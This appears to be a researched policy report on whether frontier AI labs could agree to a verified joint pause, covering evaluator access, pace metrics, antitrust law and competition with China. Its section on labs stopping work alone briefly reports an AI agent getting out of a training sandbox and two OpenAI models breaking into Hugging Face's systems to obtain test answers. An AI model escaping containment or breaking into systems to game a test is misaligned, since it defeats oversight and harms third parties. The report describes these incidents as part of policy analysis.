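Labs have had an obvious place to discuss a pause since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was not a founder and did not join in 2024.

The Forum has worked on general safety. It publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety policies, and its founding companies and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

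The 2025 agreement shows that competing labs can agree in writing on sensitive matters. However, it does not require a member that hears of a worrying capability at another company to slow down, or give that member the right to inspect the other company's training runs. The Forum has not published draft terms for a pause, a joint trigger, or a method for members to check each other's compliance. Its members could ask it to produce all three.

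### The employees' statement in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development across the industry. They jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The website lists 1,171 signatories, while press counts from that week range from 1,134 to more than 1,200.

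The signatories include people who decide what labs work on. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Of the 20 people listed first, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, three at OpenAI, three at Meta, and one each at the OpenAI Foundation and Thinking Machines. None of the 20 works at SpaceXAI, and Amodei is the only one who runs any of the five labs.

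The statement is about coordination rather than general safety, so it bears directly on a joint pause, but it is only weak evidence that the signatories want one soon. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Wildeford thought the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

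The signatories asked the government to do the work and asked nothing of their own employers. Involving a government makes sense because it can bring in companies that would otherwise refuse to join and can negotiate with China. But labs do not need a government's help to write down what they would stop or how a rival could check that they had stopped. Senior signatories could have assigned staff to draft this while they waited for an answer.

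Washington has not announced the kind of effort they requested. The closest step may be a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised the White House for moving to establish. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident and might give them practice sharing sensitive information, but it would not measure or limit the pace of AI development.

### What the Anthropic Institute has published

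Anthropic (2026) announced the Anthropic Institute in March to study the challenges that powerful AI would pose to society and to inform other researchers and the public about them. The June essay gave the institute the more specific job of preparing for a pause, through research and talks with rival labs, and Anthropic promised to publish what came out of the talks.

The clearest result so far is a set of measurements. In September, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report three things: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power among kinds of work. The company also published a snapshot of its own figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley,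 2026) described the proposal as practical.

These measurements would be useful in a joint pause, although they do not limit anything. A lab that agreed to cut its research computing would have to show how it had used its chips before and after the cut, and one that agreed to slow recursive self-improvement would have to report how much research its models were doing. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pacing, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. If other labs published the same figures using the same definitions, the labs would have a baseline for negotiations.

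Anthropic has said less about its promise to bring rivals together. It has not said publicly how many conversations it has held, named the companies that took part, or published any draft terms that came out of them. Private talks might still be useful, since competitors may speak more freely without an audience. But outsiders cannot tell whether negotiations are moving slowly or never began.

Work from outside the labs shows how detailed a plan can be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a way to verify that a lab has moved computing power away from making models more capable. Each lab would keep a database of everything its chips did, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. It would record capabilities research separately from other work, such as serving customers or monitoring AI agents, and publish each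 share. In the paper's example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a lab's computing power to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of the design would not be robust enough against cheating, because labs would have a strong incentive to disguise research as something else. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a company with a million H100 chips could still hide the work of 60,000 of them. Those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, roughly three times what it took to train GPT-4. The method would be better at confirming a large cut in research than at ruling out every large training run.

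Two people outside the labs produced this design about two months after Amodei's first essay. They left some questions for the labs to settle, such as where to draw the boundary between capabilities and safety research, but a team with access to a lab's records should find those questions easier to answer. It is therefore hard to attribute the shortage of similar documents from the labs to technical difficulty alone.

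### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in setting up a check that a pause agreement could use. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gives them equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and will publish their own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require certain redactions.

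Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It gives these evaluators less access than it gives METR, and narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The first large report showed the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the things a joint pause might limit. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers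 move faster.

That is a reasonable aim, since a report that taught rivals how to speed up would undermine a slowdown. But the redactions also mean that rivals have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore can't remove a finding and leave readers thinking the report is complete.

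The November arrangement suggests that an evaluator could tell rivals whether a lab had kept to a limit without revealing the details. But METR's task was harder than checking a simple limit, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. A limit on the share of chips used for research would be easier to judge than a limit on "AI research acceleration", which would involve the same uncertainty.

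Before the team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to be a real check. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shared a research centre with people from the labs. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and noted that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had granted.

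The small staff is a serious problem, although six people may be enough to check one well-defined limit. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is less damaging than it seems, because expelling evaluators during a pause would alert rivals at once. Independence matters most, because a competitor deciding whether to stop a valuable training run would want an inspector with no reason to favour the company being inspected.

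### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organisations reduces dependence on any one of them, but it may also leave gaps, since a violation could fall outside all four scopes if they are narrow.

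METR is on both companies' lists, so it is the closest they have to a common inspector. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to limit the same activity, METR would already have people with some access to each company and could use the same test at both. At present, it works under separate arrangements about risk. The companies have no joint limit for METR to check, and neither has announced that it will let METR tell the other whether it has slowed down.

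A pact would also need to address OpenAI's right to request delays in publishing METR's reports. A delay of several weeks might be harmless for a general safety report, but it could give a cheating lab time to finish a training run. The labs could solve this by letting METR warn the other signatories immediately and publish its full report later.

### Stopping work alone

Both companies have also shown that they can interrupt important work. In September an AI agent got out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models in response. Constantin reported that the company later said this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had paused part of its work unilaterally, and it used the experience to argue that shared rules should protect cautious labs from being left behind.

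OpenAI had taken a smaller step in July, after two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get the answers to a test. Nolan reported that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable model, an unreleased research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and adopted its 14-day waiting period.

These episodes were mainly general safety work, because each lab was responding to its own security and alignment problems, independently of its rivals. They still have some value for a joint pause, because a lab that has stopped a large project knows which teams to notify, which jobs to halt and how long it takes to restart. The waiting period is closer to something a pact would include, since other labs could adopt the same rule and embedded evaluators could check that they follow it. But Anthropic has described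 the rule as experimental, so rivals can't yet rely on it to last.

### Publishing capability figures

OpenAI published its record of log-perplexity on 22 November, and Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Labs usually keep such figures private. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Readers can compare how fast the two curves fall, but not their levels.

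Such figures can help competitors, so the exchange is better evidence of willingness to coordinate than another endorsement. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz called the company's recent disclosures "amazingly valuable to the public". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had by then.

The two chief scientists also linked the disclosures to pacing. Pachocki hoped they would support "future pacing efforts", and Kaplan wanted measures that would help prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But nobody has publicly checked either curve against a common test set, and publishing past results does not commit a company to any future limit. The scientists have started a technical discussion that a negotiation would need, but negotiators would still have to agree on a numerical limit.

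### The White House accord

On 29 September, all five labs' companies signed the same text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, for the first time in 2026. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed it (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control.

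1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

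The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no legal penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

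The accord has some value as a safety agreement, because outside auditors and board oversight could catch problems that a company's managers would rather ignore. Meta and SpaceXAI had said less than Anthropic about accepting either. But the accord does less to advance a joint pause. It sets no limit on training, no pace, and no condition under which anyone must stop. Auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so a rival may never learn what they found.

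The regular meetings may be the most useful part. They give all five labs an official reason to talk, with the White House's approval, and the accord does not prevent them from discussing limits. The companies have not published a meeting schedule, an agenda, or a deadline for producing standards.

### An older promise and the Paris Call

In May 2024, the companies behind all five labs signed a text that came closer to a pause. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

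The Seoul commitments could in principle lead all five labs to stop, but each would decide separately. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, so one may stop while another with a looser threshold continues. A company can also revise the policy that contains its threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The signatories therefore promised unilateral pauses, without the shared limit or mutual checks that would make a pause coordinated.

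Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

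Shared alerts could help a joint pause, because news of a dangerous incident might persuade several labs to stop at once. But the Paris Call sets no common risk limit or deadline, and each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. It therefore counts as general safety work rather than work on a joint pause. Google and Meta also did not sign, so it is a narrower agreement among the labs than the White House accord, even though it has more signatories.

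### Have any two labs agreed terms for a pause?

No two labs have announced terms for a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most. Each has proposed principles, given evaluators access and published figures, but they have not released a joint document that says what either would stop.

The labs are evidently holding some discussions. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman briefed OpenAI employees on three proposals the industry had discussed. The newsletter was sceptical that frontier developers would easily agree. Such talks are an advance on separate essays because a company can learn in private which terms a competitor would reject, but they are still a long way from a signed agreement.

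The labs' public exchanges suggest that they have not settled the basic terms in private either. On 30 November OpenAI was asking other labs to agree on limits but had not said where the first should be. On 4 December Kaplan explained why OpenAI's preferred measure would make a poor limit on its own. If the two companies had already chosen a measure, they would have had little reason to argue about it in public. A private draft may still exist, and lawyers worried about competition law might advise the companies not to mention it.

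The two labs have some of what they need for a short agreement: perplexity as a candidate measure, a list of other measures that might supplement it, and an evaluator with staff or access at both companies. They would still have to choose a level, a starting date, a duration, a way of handling disputes and a consequence for cheating, and decide whether the agreement could begin with only the two of them.

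### The record of each lab

The table shows the main evidence for each lab. The last column lists joint texts that the lab or its parent company has signed, none of which contains terms for a pause.

| Lab | Public statements | Research relevant to a joint pause | Parts installed in its operations | Joint texts signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expects to join a verified pause, and has called for pacing | Three measures of the pace of development, and an analysis of loss as a limit | Six METR staff, other evaluators with less access, a 14-day waiting period | Seoul commitments, Forum information-sharing agreement, White House accord, Paris Call |
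| OpenAI | Has called for common limits on superintelligence | Papers from 2019, 2020 and 2024, and the perplexity proposal | Four embedded assessors | Seoul commitments, Forum information-sharing agreement, White House accord, Paris Call |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis thinks he would advocate a joint pause, and has proposed a standards body | The 2023 paper on international institutions | None announced beyond the accord's controls | Seoul commitments, Forum information-sharing agreement, White House accord |
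| Meta | Its chief scientist signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg opposes tight control | None prominent | None announced beyond the accord's controls | Seoul commitments, Forum information-sharing agreement, White House accord |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's first pacing essay | None prominent | None announced beyond the accord's controls | Seoul commitments, White House accord |

Google DeepMind has proposed more than it has built. Hassabis's proposed standards body could vet models from every American lab, which would solve some of the problems with each company choosing its own evaluators. Google DeepMind has also expanded its research partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, including work on monitoring how models reason. This is valuable as general safety work, but the company has not announced that it will give a team like METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic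 and OpenAI would therefore have less assurance about Google DeepMind's conduct than about each other's.

Meta's position is less clear. Three of the first 20 people listed on the July statement work at Meta, including its chief scientist, and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord. Neither fact outweighs his objection to tight control, since the statement expressed employees' views and the accord does not slow anyone down. Meta has not said publicly what it would do if the other four labs stopped.

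Musk has supported a pause for longer than most of his competitors. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. The company, now SpaceXAI, has since become a frontier lab. When Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in September, he offered no terms, research or evaluators of his own. SpaceXAI therefore has the largest gap of any of the labs between public support for a pause and visible preparation for one.

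### Money, staff and deadlines

No lab has published a budget or headcount for work on a joint pause, or a target date for draft terms. Most of the public figures concern general safety, such as the more than $10 million in the Frontier Model Forum's fund. The most specific figure for something a pact could use is the six METR staff at Anthropic, who spend their time on risk assessments.

Basu noted in September that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new private funding, about 3,000 times the minimum size of the Forum's fund. The comparison is unfair in one way, because data centres cost far more than negotiators. A team of perhaps 20 lawyers, engineers and policy staff could draft an agreement between two labs, test it on old training records and circulate it for comment, at negligible cost to either company.

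Some of this spending may be part of ordinary budgets. Staff who build records of computing use, secure model weights or prepare for evaluators may be making a pause easier without describing their work that way. Labs may also have good reasons to keep their negotiating positions secret. But they could publish a headcount, a budget or a target date for a draft without revealing anything about how they train their models.

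## Which obstacles can a lab not remove by itself?

No two labs have published terms for a joint pause, and a shortage of money or staff can hardly explain why. The labs might blame outside obstacles that no lab can remove alone. American antitrust law punishes some agreements between competitors, the Trump administration has shown little interest in a slowdown, and Chinese companies could overtake American companies that paused. But each of these obstacles blocks only some of the steps towards a joint pause.

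### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing. If the only two cement makers in a region agree to each shut a kiln, cement becomes scarcer and builders pay more, even if they never discuss prices with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and judges treat agreements to limit output as among the worst.

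In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) points out that a joint pause would have the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products that customers want.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the court asks whether they could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning the court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output usually fall under this rule, unless the limit is a necessary part of a wider, useful collaboration.

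Safety would be a risky defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous. A lab that defended a pause by saying that racing makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

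The labs could argue that AI is different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that began only when a model failed a safety test. Labs might also argue that common safety rules help competition by making customers more willing to trust AI. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh these arguments against years of litigation and the risk of paying three times the plaintiffs' losses. That risk would remain even if the federal government declined to sue, because customers and state attorneys general can sue too.

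The danger depends heavily on how the labs design the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In this scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until those abilities are under control. The table also includes a law he suggests, which would make pausing compulsory.

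| Design | What would make labs stop | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab's own decision, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still halts another lab's work |
| Formal agreement | The labs' promises to one another | High, because a court might find it illegal per se |
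| Act of Congress | A legal duty to stop at a set threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help each lab believe that the others had stopped, but they would also put the labs in legal danger, because they would be evidence proving in court that the labs had an agreement. A joint trigger is especially risky because it consists of promises between competitors to jointly limit their work.

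### What the law allows without an exemption

A lab can pause on its own, and its rivals can copy it. If Anthropic lengthened its 14-day waiting period and OpenAI adopted the same rule because it seemed wise, the two would not have made an agreement, even if Anthropic had hoped OpenAI would follow. But courts can infer an agreement from other evidence, such as private talks shortly before both companies changed course. A lab is therefore legally safest when it acts for its own reasons and doesn't make its action depend on a rival's. Most of the labs' offers to slow down are conditional, so they carry more legal risk.

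Competitors can also write technical standards together, and courts usually judge these under the rule of reason. Labs could agree on how to measure a model's loss, count the chips used for research or report an incident. A shared method for measuring research computing would be much easier to defend than a shared cap on it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute, gives further protection to joint research, but it does not cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. The act could therefore help labs build verification tools together, but it would not protect the pause those tools would verify. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

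Companies can also lobby together for regulation, even if the rules they want would reduce competition. The Supreme Court has protected such petitions from the Sherman Act since 1961. The labs could jointly draft a bill that required all of them to pause and ask Congress to pass it. But the protection covers only the lobbying, so they couldn't safely begin the pause among themselves while Congress considered the bill.

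### The waiver and the lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then spent several weeks working together.

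The two chief executives may not have disagreed much. Altman was talking about safety work, much of which is legal without a waiver, while Amodei's plan also included limits on the pace of development. But Lehane's remark shows that three of the leading labs were working together even without a waiver.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they seek triple damages and a court order. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as people who pay for the companies' services.

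The plaintiffs say that the companies' leaders proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse the labs of inventing their safety concerns.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that there was an agreement, but the September statements contained few terms. Musk's endorsement was three words long, Altman's firm promise was about evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models that month. The labs did not say what they would stop, which may help them in court. Still, the plaintiffs filed only six days after Amodei's essay, so a cautious lawyer might advise a chief executive against even praising a rival's restraint.

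### Do the labs need an exemption?

Some senators were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei asked for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they at one point secured a narrow version in that year's defence policy bill. A July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would have exempted labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such an exemption would let labs warn one another about dangers but not agree to stop training. Congress had not enacted any exemption when the consumers sued.

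Most antitrust experts questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption for the labs. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber asked them how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that the labs needed no exemption but that guidance from officials would be useful. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because officials can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

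Several of these experts were more confident than Felstead that the rule of reason could handle genuine cooperation on safety. He thinks a court might never apply that rule to a formal pause, because it could find the pause illegal per se. A lab could reduce this uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, as some of the Chamber's experts recommended. In these letters, officials say whether they currently intend to challenge a proposed plan, but the letters do not bind private plaintiffs.

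To request a letter, the labs would have to describe a specific plan, including who would stop what, for how long, and who would check. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have instead approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. That is a much larger request than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and more likely to arouse suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

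American permission to coordinate a pause would not apply abroad. European Union law also bans agreements that limit production or technical development, and the labs sell their models there. Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei is seeking an American waiver, but that the labs have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a binding pact among labs to limit development. It does not prevent a lab acting alone from pausing, admitting evaluators, publishing its figures, drafting a bill or asking officials about a specific plan.

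### The Trump administration's position

The administration's first response to the September essay was hostile. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The next day Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration has also called the companies' efforts to get an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from new competitors.

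The suspicion is reasonable when a rule would be expensive for small companies to follow, as a licence might be. It is less persuasive against a cap on only the largest training runs, which would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. Officials could ask for the text of a proposed pact and check which kind of rule it contains.

Trump later became somewhat more open to safety measures. The White House accord followed at the end of September, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). By the end of November, the administration had accepted voluntary safety measures but had not endorsed a joint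 slowdown or a law to enforce one.

### What official support would a joint pause need?

The obstacles depend on which labs take part. If only Anthropic and OpenAI joined, they would mainly need some assurance that the government would not sue them. If Meta or SpaceXAI refused, the others might want a law that bound every American lab. A pause that included Chinese labs would need negotiations between governments.

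*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment discussion, describes similar tasks for the government, which would have to remove legal barriers, turn the industry's standard into law so that no company could defect, and eventually extend the arrangement abroad. Leicht thought in September that Trump was not interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. He added that the administration might even use antitrust law to stop the labs from coordinating.

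Leicht says that before the government does its part, the labs have to agree on what counts as paced development, and then on how to check that everyone complies. As of mid-September, he had seen little serious response from other companies to Amodei's ideas on either question.

The administration's position thus blocks a compulsory pause and an international one. It also makes a voluntary pact riskier, because the labs can't count on officials to tolerate it. But a single lab can draft a standard, test it on its own records and let evaluators report whether it works, all without the president's support. Having a tested proposal already available would let officials act much sooner if the administration changed its mind after a serious incident.

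### How China limits an American slowdown

Because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows.

Under simple assumptions, a slowdown confined to American labs can delay their progress by no more than the length of their lead before China catches up. If the labs had a six-month lead and stopped completely, China would catch up in six months at its present speed. Slowing down instead of stopping would spread the same delay over a longer period. If the American labs worked at half speed, China would catch up in 12 months, by which time they would have made six months of progress and be six months behind their original schedule.

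The assumptions may be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs learn partly by imitating American models and might also slow down if those models stopped improving. But a Chinese lab that stole an American model's weights could erase most of the American lead almost immediately.

Estimates of the lead vary with what people compare, and some are shorter than Amodei's 6 to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated in December that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Such comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

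Measuring the American lead in months may also miss the country's most important advantage, computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the research lead is only a few months but estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable.

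On these figures, an American lab could cut its research computing by about 70%, roughly the size of the cut in Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, and still match the Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab kept using the same share of its computing power for research as the American lab did before the cut, the two would progress at about the same speed and the American lead would last. Competition with China is therefore a much weaker reason to reject a large slowdown than to reject a complete stop.

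American labs might be able to recover even from a stop that used up their whole lead. Suppose they were six months ahead, stopped for nine months and restarted three months behind. If they then worked 1.9 times as fast as their Chinese rivals, they would catch up in a little over three months. But by the restart, the Chinese labs might have better AI models to help with their research, which could reduce or eliminate the American advantage in speed.

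Parrack considers several ways the wider argument could fail. China might combine its companies' chips in one project while American labs kept theirs separate, or it might get many more chips because export controls failed. He also thinks a steadier pace might lose the labs less time than it seems, because accidents are already slowing them. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have each delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

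Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a short Chinese lead would be tolerable, a pause could last longer than the American lead. Amodei's fear is more convincing if self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one within months, though racing would also be most dangerous in that situation.

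### Would China slow down too?

Beijing's first public response was negative. In September, its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this partly reflected opposition to American attempts to contain China's economy, and that Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

The two governments have since moved a little closer. While hosting a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up the hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng.

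Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Neither the agency nor the essay offered to slow Chinese labs, but both make it harder to argue that Beijing will never take the risk seriously.

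Amodei would start with agreements that require less of each side than a pause. ABC News reports that he considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

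Lifland and his colleagues would begin with an American pause, partly because it might persuade China that the United States was serious. An American request for restraint is easy to dismiss as a trick while American labs are racing. A pause would set those labs back, so it would be better evidence that they believed their own warnings. The setback could also be limited in advance. If the lead were six months, a two-month pause would use up about a third of it, and the labs could resume if the talks failed.

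A pause by American labs might still fail as a signal to China. Chinese leaders could treat it as a chance to catch up, or suspect that the labs were continuing in secret. Export controls could also make the offer look like another attempt to contain China. If only one American lab stopped, Chinese leaders would see the others still racing and could reasonably conclude that the United States had not changed course. The argument is therefore much stronger for a pause by all the leading American labs than for one by Anthropic alone.

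Competition with China makes a long pause hard to defend unless China joins, but it does not rule out a short pause among American labs, or a slowdown that their advantage in computing power could offset. A single lab can also give everyone more time by protecting its own models from theft. Parrack warns that the labs are not on track to keep out a hostile state and would probably need help, but a lab can begin much of that work without a rival's agreement.

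## Can one lab's first step bring the others along?

A lab can slow down immediately, without a treaty, an antitrust waiver or a change in Chinese government policy. If a rival also slows down in response, the first lab may have started a joint slowdown, but if none does, it has mostly lost time. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice during the Cold War, when each offered to disarm if the other did, but neither trusted the other to follow through.

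### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make a small concession without waiting for a treaty and invite the other to make one in return. If the other side did, the first would make a slightly larger concession, and so on. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

He set out rules for these steps. A government should announce each one in advance, explain that it was part of a deliberate policy, and carry it out on schedule whether or not the rival had promised anything. It should choose steps the rival could check, and continue for a while even without a response, because a suspicious rival might need to see several steps before it believed them. It should also keep enough weapons to retaliate, so that a rival who took advantage of a concession would gain little.

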